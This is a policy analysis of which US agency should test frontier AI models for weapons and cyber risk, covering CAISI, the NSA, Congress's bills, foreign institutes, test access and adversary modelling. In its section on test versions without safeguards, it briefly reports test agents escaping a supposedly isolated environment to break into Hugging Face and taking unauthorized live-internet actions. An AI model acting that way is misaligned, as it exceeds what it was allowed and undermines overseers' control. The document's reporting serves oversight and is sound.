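The Washington Post reported on 11 May that the administration was split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating models (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). One source called the dispute a "knife fight". The Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, had proposed a large evaluation center inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence community. Commerce officials opposed the proposal.

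MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026) quotes the Post as reporting that some at Commerce thought CAISI was better placed because it already had a robust evaluation system and staff with advanced degrees. The Next Web adds the objections that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies ran the tests and that other countries would regard American safety testing as a weapon. National security officials replied that a model able to break into computer systems by itself was a matter for intelligence agencies, not a standards body.

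The argument became mixed up with a second one, over whether testing should be mandatory. One of the Post's sources said some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere wanted it to be. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested treating models like new drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before sale. Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, distrusted heavy testing, whoever did it.

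By the following week, officials had a narrower plan in which the NSA might run classified tests on models that companies volunteered. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* described this as a sign that the White House wanted the intelligence community to lead.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, when some executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the reversal to a phone call from Sacks, who warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, cites the Post's reporting that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to the president.

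The Next Web reported that the abandoned draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required companies to report on their most powerful systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein, working from the leaked text, instead describe a voluntary scheme in which the NSA would have led the classified benchmarking. Their version is more reliable because it matches BGR's comparison of the draft and final orders in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

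Apart from the shorter period of early access, the lobbying firm BGR found one notable difference between the draft order and the one Trump signed on 2 June. The signed order names the secretary of commerce among the officials to consult, while the draft had skipped the secretary and named the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute. This change raised Commerce's status slightly but left the decision on covered models with the NSA.

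The order therefore settled the cyber question in the NSA's favor and left testing voluntary. It did not create the center under the Director of National Intelligence.

The contest over CAISI also continued after the order was signed. The following week, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The Journal reported that some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to let CAISI publish where possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised the NSA's cyber expertise but called CAISI a trusted resource for developers.

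CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The move would have given Cairncross much of the influence over testing that he had sought in May, without a new center.

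That report also cites a senior Commerce Department official as saying that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help run CAISI about six months earlier. If so, he had offered to share control before the dispute became public, which complicates the story that Commerce was defending its territory.

### CAISI with borrowed experts

The best reason to let CAISI lead is that developers already give it their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Görgen says it has done 40 evaluations of models before their release. OpenAI has lobbied for it to have more money and responsibility.

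This support should also make outsiders a little wary, because CAISI cannot delay a release or fine anyone, and companies have obvious reasons to favor a tester with no power over them.

CAISI does not have its own weapons designers or reports from agents abroad, but no candidate has all the expertise and intelligence needed. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) makes this point about the whole government and notes that biological and chemical weapons are not really the NSA's field. If every candidate has to borrow experts, the ability to work with other agencies matters more than who employs the most specialists. The TRAINS Taskforce was set up for sharing experts between agencies.

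The main objection to CAISI leading is that it is too weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The director who took over after April's forced resignation left within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. The administration has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that it could have reviewed all the models likely to arrive in a 90-day window.

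CAISI needs money and a permanent director, but these are easier to supply than trust or a track record, so their absence is not a reason to start again elsewhere. The loss of independence is more serious. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it prominence and funds. Both could happen, but a law that gave the director a fixed term and protected the right to publish unclassified results would reduce the risk of interference.

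An agency also needs some authority to borrow experts. Since Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum, CAISI has depended on other agencies' goodwill, and a laboratory that lends it a virologist can recall her whenever it needs her.

### A center inside the intelligence community

The strongest argument for the intelligence agencies is their knowledge of real plots. They also have secure facilities and many skilled computer scientists. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. But he was talking about hacking, and he wanted Commerce to have a role too, so his remark doesn't support having intelligence agencies lead the vetting for biological risks.

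The NSA was already testing Mythos at the time, Defense One reported. This weakens Commerce's claim that companies would refuse to work with intelligence agencies, at least on cyber. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has given companies reason to be nervous. In February it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a civil liberties institute. Commerce has given companies reason to be nervous too. The Brennan Center reports that it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which raised questions about whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had played a part.

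The intelligence community has less expertise in weapons risk than its reputation suggests. Tulsi Gabbard closed ODNI's National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center while she was director (The Washington Times, 2026). An evaluation center at ODNI would first have to replace specialists the office recently gave up.

ODNI's independence is also doubtful. In The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, two former officials and one serving official say that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) argue in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that ODNI has lost rigor and political neutrality. Curlee is not a neutral witness, since she says the administration fired her from the National Security Council, but the Straits Times report draws on several other people. According to that report, Jay Clayton, who now runs ODNI, has resumed some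 of the briefings that stopped under Gabbard.

Görgen worries most about secrecy. He compares the NSA with the FDA, which takes public comments on its rules and whose decisions people can challenge in court. Freedom of information law does apply to intelligence agencies, so he exaggerates when he calls their proceedings exempt, but the law's exemptions would probably cover almost everything in a vetting file. The NSA also looks for software flaws to exploit, so it has an interest beyond vetting in any model that finds them.

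ControlAI, a campaign group, advises against putting the testing body in the Defense Department or the intelligence community because the rules protecting US persons would make it hard to deal with American companies. This reason is only partly right, because those rules restrict studying users' conversations much more than testing a model that its developer has offered.

Uren proposes a compromise that answers most of these objections. The intelligence community would take part wherever it has the specialists but would not lead the assessment. For CBRN testing, that would mean intelligence agencies describe realistic adversaries and check results against secret reporting, while a civilian agency runs the program.

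### The Energy Department

The Energy Department knows more about nuclear weapons than any other civilian department and already controls the secret designs. Its laboratories also do biological research and own some of the world's fastest computers, so they could test a model without sending it elsewhere. Senator Maria Cantwell argued at a hearing in July 2026 that the federal government should lead the testing, and she named the national laboratories and experts in biodefense and nuclear security. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* also quotes a witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who thought voluntary self-certification was far too weak for a danger this large.

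The objection is that knowing about weapons is different from measuring uplift. A physicist who has spent 20 years on warheads may be a poor judge of what would confuse a beginner. The health agencies have much of the government's knowledge of disease. Habits of secrecy that make sense for warhead designs could also spread to biological results that outside scientists ought to check. The department also has a stake in AI's success, because its laboratories work with leading developers on the Genesis Mission, a program that Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

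Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A testing office inside the Energy Department could have its own head and budget, separate from the people who buy and build AI. Even so, the case for the department is overwhelming only for nuclear and radiological tests. It could also lead on biology, but it would need help from the health agencies, much as CAISI would.

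### A new agency or a coordinating office

Unlike every existing candidate, a new agency could have a law written for the job. ControlAI proposes moving the testing institute out of the Commerce Department and putting it under a commission with roughly equal numbers from each party, like the one that runs the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commissioners could publish awkward results with less fear of losing their jobs, provided the courts let Congress protect them from dismissal.

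Such an agency would need an act of Congress, offices and staff, and it would have to recruit from the small group of specialists that CAISI and the laboratories already employ. The comparison with the FDA is also imperfect, because a drug company can test its product on volunteers, whereas an AI regulator would have to base its decisions on substitute tests, and companies would dispute its rulings.

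A coordinating office would be cheaper. The usual model is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through which the Treasury and other agencies use existing staff to review foreign purchases of American companies. Its decisions matter because the law sets deadlines and lets the president block a deal. Without similar powers, an AI version could only ask its members to cooperate. The Washington Times notes that the coordinating centers at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) often had much the same missions as the agencies they oversaw, which led to disputes over jurisdiction and duplicated work.

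The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing the government now has to a testing authority, but it isn't one yet. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether the new role would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have at some point favored most of these arrangements. No proposal in the table was law as of November 2026, and any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

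| Proposal | Who would lead | Main powers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group's framework (April 2024) | Four options: an interagency body, Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Oversight of advanced hardware and of developing and releasing frontier models | Never a bill itself; led to the next one |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | A new office in Commerce | Testing and security standards; a ban on deploying risky models | Lapsed |
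| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Energy | Compulsory testing; fines for deploying a model outside the program | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Licensed private assessors | Audits of frontier developers | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Licensed private assessors | Reviews of the largest developers' safety plans and practices | Not passed |
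| Senator Hassan's plans (November 2026) | Not named | No release until a company shows that it has safeguards; reports to the police | To follow hearings in 2027 |

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote their framework because they wanted Congress to deal separately with extreme AI risks, which they listed as biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). They left the choice of agency open, but their preferred model for an interagency body was CFIUS, according to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* describes the staff they wanted for whichever body led, which included its own AI scientists and specialists on loan from other agencies.

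By December 2024 the senators, now joined by Maggie Hassan, had settled on Commerce. Hassan's office presented the new AI Safety Review Office as a partner for industry in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. FedScoop reported that an under secretary confirmed by the Senate would run the office and issue a "take-home test" that developers could use on their own systems. But the bill would also have prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The senators introduced it on 19 December, two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no real chance of passing.

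The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge and give it much stronger powers. Developers of advanced systems would have to join the department's testing program and supply their code, training data and model parameters on request. Those that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. With penalties like these, it matters much less which agency companies trust and more who can overrule the agency, since a mistaken finding could keep a harmless product off the market.

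Two 2026 House proposals from the Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Great American AI Act* and *The Frontier Act*, instead rely on licensed outside assessors called IVOs (usually short for independent verification organizations). Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. Their reviews might catch a company that ignores its own rules, but they are a poor substitute for government testing in this field, because a private auditor would not normally have access to nuclear weapon designs or intelligence on terrorist plots.

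Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. At her request, investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, got four popular AI services to produce attack plans, and she wants legislation in response. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she said a company should not release a new model until it is clear that its safeguards would prevent such use. She also wants companies held to a high standard in reporting bad actors to law enforcement, and said Democrats aim to combine the work of several committees into one package.

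Hassan has not said which agency would decide whether a company had shown enough. Her committee oversees Homeland Security, but that department has just lost its weapons of mass destruction office. Commerce, her choice in 2024, seems more likely. Any bill would also need either the signature of a president who has repeatedly rejected AI regulation or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

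### The Select Agent precedent

The United States already divides responsibility for one kind of weapons risk between scientists and police. The Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress strengthened in 2002 after someone sent anthrax through the mail, regulates about 60 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The CDC handles those that threaten people, the Department of Agriculture handles those that threaten crops and livestock, and they share the ones that threaten both.

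A laboratory registers with one of these agencies, submits safety and security plans and accepts inspections. Anyone who will have access to the agents sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The bureau searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for grounds that Congress has listed, such as a serious conviction or suspected involvement with terrorists. It sends the result to the health or agriculture agency, which grants or refuses access. The FBI screens people without having to assess laboratory safety, which is left to the agencies' biologists.

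That division would suit AI testing well. A technical agency could assess models and the conditions for using them while the FBI checked people. But the FBI vets a few thousand laboratory workers a year, and popular AI services have hundreds of millions of users. Screening all of them would be impossible, and very intrusive if it were possible. FBI vetting is more comparable to screening smaller groups, such as outside testers or researchers who want a version of a model with fewer restrictions on biology. A vaccine laboratory whose staff already have FBI clearance might be a sensible place to start.

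The program also depends on a list of dangerous materials. *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI'*, in the Deseret News, reports that Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a Senate hearing in 2023 that anthrax is hard to get because it is on such a list, but that AI might help someone make a pathogen that is on no list. An AI regulator would need to define dangerous abilities instead of listing dangerous materials, and revise those definitions often. A company that has published a model's parameters also cannot get them back, whereas a laboratory can lock its freezer and count the vials.

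A records check does not reveal what a trusted person will do later. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefense scientist whose job gave him access to the bacterium. In 2017 the GAO criticized the program for lacking full independence, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run it, also run some of the laboratories it regulates. The same problem would arise if the Energy Department had to approve a model that its own laboratories were using.

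The program is also legally binding, because possessing a listed agent without registration is a crime. A laboratory therefore cannot withdraw just because it dislikes the inspectors. An AI version based on voluntary agreements would have the same division of labor but lack the legal power that makes it work.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain chose a civilian body with close ties to the security agencies, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA.

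The government strengthened those ties in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists at Porton Down study defenses against chemical and biological weapons. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counterterrorism. These arrangements are close to what Uren recommends for the United States.

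Funding explains a large part of the difference between CAISI and its British counterpart. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. Early support from the prime minister probably helped too, by giving other departments less reason to compete for the work. The British institute depends on companies' cooperation because it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It can publish research because it sits in a science ministry, but its work with the security agencies is largely out of public view.

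The European Union has the opposite combination. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act. Developers of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the code of practice accompanying the law says include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

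The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, as does the AI Act. The AI Office cannot order the French or German intelligence services to share what they know about a plot, and it has no spies or weapons laboratory of its own. France is the only member with nuclear weapons, so the Office would probably need French help to tell whether a model had revealed a real nuclear design secret. It can hire contractors for other expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating models, including one contract for CBRN risks. Those contractors can test a model's knowledge of biology, but they will see secret evidence about real plots only if a national government shares it.

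## Preparing a test: access to the model and a realistic adversary

To test a model for weapons risk, testers need access to it in a form that shows what it can do, and they need to decide whose behavior to imitate. The developer controls the model, and police and intelligence agencies hold much of the evidence about the people who might misuse it. Neither side can share everything, because a leading model is worth billions of dollars and the agencies' files can expose informants.

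### The agreements with CAISI

In the United States, access to an unreleased model usually comes through a voluntary agreement between its developer and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024 and have since updated the terms, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta and Nvidia are not among the five.

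The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST doesn't break these down by subject, so weapons tests could be most of them or only a few, and CAISI may have run some of the tests after release.

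Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none at all. If a tester asks an ordinary version 100 hard chemistry questions and it refuses 95, the tester learns that the refusals work on those 95 questions, but not whether the model could have answered them. That matters because someone may find a way around the refusals. Testing a version without safeguards shows roughly the most help a user could get from the model. Testers can then try the version meant for the public to see how much of that help the safeguards remove.

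A version without safeguards is also riskier to keep. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI loosened a model's cybersecurity safeguards for a test in a supposedly isolated environment, and the agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. These were hacking tests, but a weapons test that lets a model use tools runs a similar risk. Disconnecting the computers from the internet removes most of that risk. It also makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a real user would let the model search the web, though testers can load a saved copy of useful websites.

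The timing of a test also involves a compromise. Developers keep training a model until shortly before its release, so a later test describes the released model more accurately but leaves the developer less time to fix problems. In August, officials briefing companies on the separate voluntary program created by Trump's June order reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. That program allows at most 30 days of access, so a serious finding would probably arrive when the company already had a launch date.

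A test after release can catch problems that no earlier test could. The developer may have updated the model or connected it to new tools, and users may have bypassed the safeguards in ways the testers never thought of.

### Computers and clearances

The simplest arrangement is for the testers to send questions to a model on the developer's servers. This keeps the model's parameters inside the company, but it also puts the government's questions there. A list of questions drawn from secret reporting could reveal which plots an agency knows about and which gaps in a weapon design worry it most. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but the government would depend on that promise and on the company's defenses against hackers.

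Copying the model onto a classified government computer keeps the questions secret, but the company then has to trust the government with its most valuable property. The government also needs a large number of suitable chips, and engineers who can run the model as well as its developer does. A badly configured copy could perform worse than the real product and make a dangerous model look safe.

Under the voluntary program, the government is to keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log every use in detail, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If a model leaked, investigators could use the logs to check who had opened it, and the company would have some evidence of whether the leak came from the government.

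A third possibility is a commercial data center that a cloud company runs for classified work. Microsoft and Amazon both have such centers, with plenty of computing power and staff with clearances. But Microsoft also develops models, so a competitor testing its model there would want to know which Microsoft employees could access the parameters.

Software may eventually make the choice easier. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose program PySyft lets researchers analyze data without seeing or copying it. In principle, testers could use similar methods to run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. But the agreement is for research, and running a very large model this way may be slow or expensive, so secure rooms and cleared staff will probably remain the standard method for some time.

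Congress dealt with a small part of the problem in the 2026 defense authorization act, which requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for secure computers on which its agencies can test models before buying them (ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). The provision does not apply to CAISI or the national laboratories, which are outside the intelligence community. Adopting the same standards might still help them, because a developer that had to meet only one standard for secure testing would be more willing to work with several agencies.

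The people who work on a classified test need security clearance, just as the computers need approval. The test needs someone who knows how to get the best out of the model, and that person often works for the developer. A clearance can take months, and the government rarely gives one to anyone who isn't a US citizen, which rules out many of the industry's best researchers. A top-secret clearance is not always enough. Laboratory staff who work with nuclear weapon designs normally need the Energy Department's own clearance, called a Q clearance, and a specific reason to see the material.

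The alternative is to teach government scientists to run the model. The NNSA already had the cleared staff and secure facilities when it tested Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret setting. PNNL, one of the ten national laboratories in TRAINS, sent the head of its generative AI work and an applied research psychologist to the taskforce (PNNL, 2024). A psychologist is useful in weapons testing because uplift depends on what people do with a model's answers, including whether they notice the wrong ones.

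Allies also want access. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their newest models until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If agencies have to test a model one after another, the last may not get it before its release, and a useful second opinion on weapons risk would be lost. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that documents published with several leading models listed weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. The British may just publicize more of their work, but the United States loses little by letting a close ally test the models too.

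### What developers may be told

Developers want to know in advance whether the government will consider their models dangerous. The cyber threshold is classified, and the White House has also kept the rules of the voluntary program secret, although the order did not require it to keep them secret (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Theresa Payton, chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, said nobody understood very well what would put a model "in the penalty box" (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

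The administration's defenders told Mitchell that national security required the secrecy and that the rules were still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that there could be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he saw none for hiding how the program works. A weapons test would need the same distinction between its questions and its procedure. An adversary would learn from published questions what the government considers hard to find out. Publishing the procedure, including how long the government may keep a model and who may use it, would mostly help companies prepare.

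Testers also have a scientific reason to hide their questions from developers. If a model has seen the questions in training, its score no longer shows how well it can answer new ones. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI and kept its 600 questions private for this reason (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Testers can keep questions from developers without classifying the benchmark.

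Reporting the results raises the same difficulty. If the government tells a company that its model answered a question about nuclear weapons correctly, it confirms the answer. It could instead say only that the model gives serious help in some broad area, but an engineer can't do much with that. The best compromise is probably to show the transcripts to a few employees with security clearances, who can design a fix without telling their colleagues exactly what it is for.

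CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that under the voluntary program, neither the government nor the company has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to disclose that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". His statement does not show whether the review covered pathogens.

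### Open-weight models

On 4 August 2026, White House officials told developers that the voluntary program would not cover open-weight models. Axios reported that they had defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in Las Vegas that he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI.

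The exclusion might not last. Mitchell reported that officials at the August meeting said they were considering adding open models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached the frontier. Because the rules are secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether it has included them.

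The program tests for hacking, so the exclusion did not cancel any weapons test, but it removed a chance to add questions about biology or chemistry.

Once an open-weight model is released, a national laboratory can download it, run it on a classified computer and remove its safeguards without telling the developer. CAISI evaluated the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST lists a later assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. But as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer has no control over the model after release, so a test at that stage can only warn people. A test before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for a closed one.

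Supporters of the exclusion can reply that open models usually trail the best closed ones, so the government will already have tested something more capable. This argument works if the closed model turned out to be harmless. But if it was dangerous and its developer released it behind strong safeguards, an open model may reach the same level a year later, and a determined user will be able to remove any safeguards it has. The government would have learned of the danger from the earlier test, but the test alone would not have prevented it.

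Chinese developers are harder to bring into the framework, because it is voluntary and companies in China are unlikely to cooperate with an American program. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, who rightly said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. This doesn't justify leaving out American open models, because the government can ask their developers to cooperate.

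The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the laboratories would regularly release open models that had passed independent risk evaluations. This would rightly put the test before the release. The evaluators would still need the government's help on nuclear questions, as would the private assessors in the House bills.

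### What investigators and analysts know

Once testers have access to a model, they need to know about past plots to decide what kind of adversary to simulate. Two cases have shaped most thinking on the subject.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited science graduates and gave them laboratories. Its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

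Asahara's motives were partly practical. His followers attacked Matsumoto to stop judges there from ruling against the movement in a land dispute, and they attacked the subway to disrupt a police raid they had learned was coming. They were therefore working in a hurry and using what they already had.

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and several colleagues interviewed jailed members of Aum for a study published in 2011. They concluded that the group's strict hierarchy had made it easy to start and pay for weapons programs but had distorted the work itself. Asahara trusted a small circle of loyal followers, who were not always the best scientists, and subordinates had little reason to bring him bad news. A model that could answer scientific questions would have helped with some of Aum's problems, but less with those caused by a leader who promoted people for devotion.

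The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, are almost the opposite case. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible, needed no recruits or money, because he had decades of experience and a government laboratory. The Justice Department suggested that he feared for the future of an anthrax vaccine he had worked on and hoped a scare would revive interest in it.

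Nobody tested this account in court, because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. A model of insiders based on Ivins therefore relies on the investigators' inferences, especially about his motive.

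Most other cases did not get nearly as far. They can still be useful, because a failed plotter's notes, purchases and messages show what he found difficult. But investigators have to read them carefully, because in many American terrorism cases undercover agents supplied a fake weapon. The court records in those cases contain plenty of evidence of the defendant's intent but almost none of his ability to make a weapon.

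### From a case to an assumed adversary

To test a model against an adversary like Aum Shinrikyo, testers have to turn the case into conditions they can reproduce. An investigator first removes the names and any details that would reveal a source, leaving a description of the people's training, money, time, helpers and obstacles. The testers then recruit people with similar training, give them similar limits and set a harmless task that presents the same kind of obstacle. They also decide what the comparison group may use, since a well-funded adversary could hire a consultant, while a teenager might have only a search engine.

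The first two profiles in the table loosely follow the cases above. The third describes the person people usually have in mind when they worry about chatbots.

| | Wealthy group | Trusted insider | Lone beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Several science graduates, few with directly relevant experience | Years of specialist work | None beyond school |
| Resources | Buildings, equipment, front companies | An employer's laboratory | Savings and a spare room |
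| Time | Years, then a sudden deadline | Months of unsupervised hours | Weeks or months, with no one to consult |
| Likely obstacle | Poor management and lack of practical skill | Avoiding notice | Not recognizing his own mistakes |
| Suitable test participants | Small teams of recent graduates | Experienced scientists | People with no laboratory background |
| Comparison without AI | Textbooks, journals and paid advice | Own knowledge and colleagues | Internet search |

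The adversary's profile can completely change the result of a test. A model that patiently explains the basics might transform a beginner's chances but give an expert little help. If a model makes one mistake in 20, an expert might still find it very helpful because they would spot the mistakes, while a beginner would miss them and might find the model useless. An analysis of a laboratory trial from 2025, summarized by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models frequently gave novices incorrect advice.

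Scale's researchers designed DualChem with a novice in mind, one of them told FedScoop. That is reasonable, because novices far outnumber experts. But a good score on a test for novices doesn't show that a model is safe in the hands of an insider, so testers should state the assumed adversary next to every result.

Case histories also suggest skills to test that a scientist might overlook. Aum had trouble with management, so a test could check whether a model can plan a project, divide it among people and notice when a subordinate's report is too good to be true. A chemistry exam wouldn't measure these skills. Newer models work as agents that carry out long tasks with little help, so they may be better substitutes for a competent manager than the chatbots of a few years ago.

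Investigators must also share the information with testers legally. Court rules restrict what prosecutors may pass on from a grand jury, and intelligence agencies have to protect their sources. Agencies often deal with this by writing a shorter version of a report for readers with lower clearances. A profile that combines several cases works in a similar way, and it also prevents readers from recognizing any single plot. If the FBI were assigned this work, its files would be the natural source for American cases.

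### Estimating the extra attacks

A test measures how much a model improves the chances of someone who tries. To work out how many more attacks this would cause, one also has to know how many people try:

**extra successes a year = N × a × (s1 − s0)**

Here N is the number of people who seriously intend to carry out such an attack, and a is the share of them who try in a given year. The chance that an attempt succeeds is s0 without the model and s1 with it.

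Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people intend to carry out an attack and 1% of them try each year, or 10 attempts. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and 0.3% with it. The model adds 1,000 × 0.01 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. Successful attacks would go from one a century to one every 33 years.

No agency can estimate all four terms.

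| Term | Who is best placed to estimate it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| N, people with intent | CIA and NSA abroad, FBI at home | Careful plotters keep quiet |
| a, share who try each year | FBI and CIA, from case files | Boasting can look like planning |
| s0, success without the model | National laboratories and military scientists, using the case files | Hardly any successes to count |
| s1, success with the model | CAISI and the national laboratories, through tests | The tests use harmless substitutes |

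The estimate depends heavily on the agencies' figures, and even a perfect test of the model would not reduce the uncertainty in them. If the true number of people with intent were anywhere from 300 to 3,000 and the share who try anywhere from 0.3% to 3%, the same model could add anything from one attack every 560 years to one every five or six years.

A developer can compare a new model with its predecessor without the agencies' secret intelligence. If one model raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points and the other by 0.1, and the same people could use either, the first adds twice as much risk regardless of how many people that is. The developer does need the intelligence to judge whether the risk is large enough to justify delaying a release.

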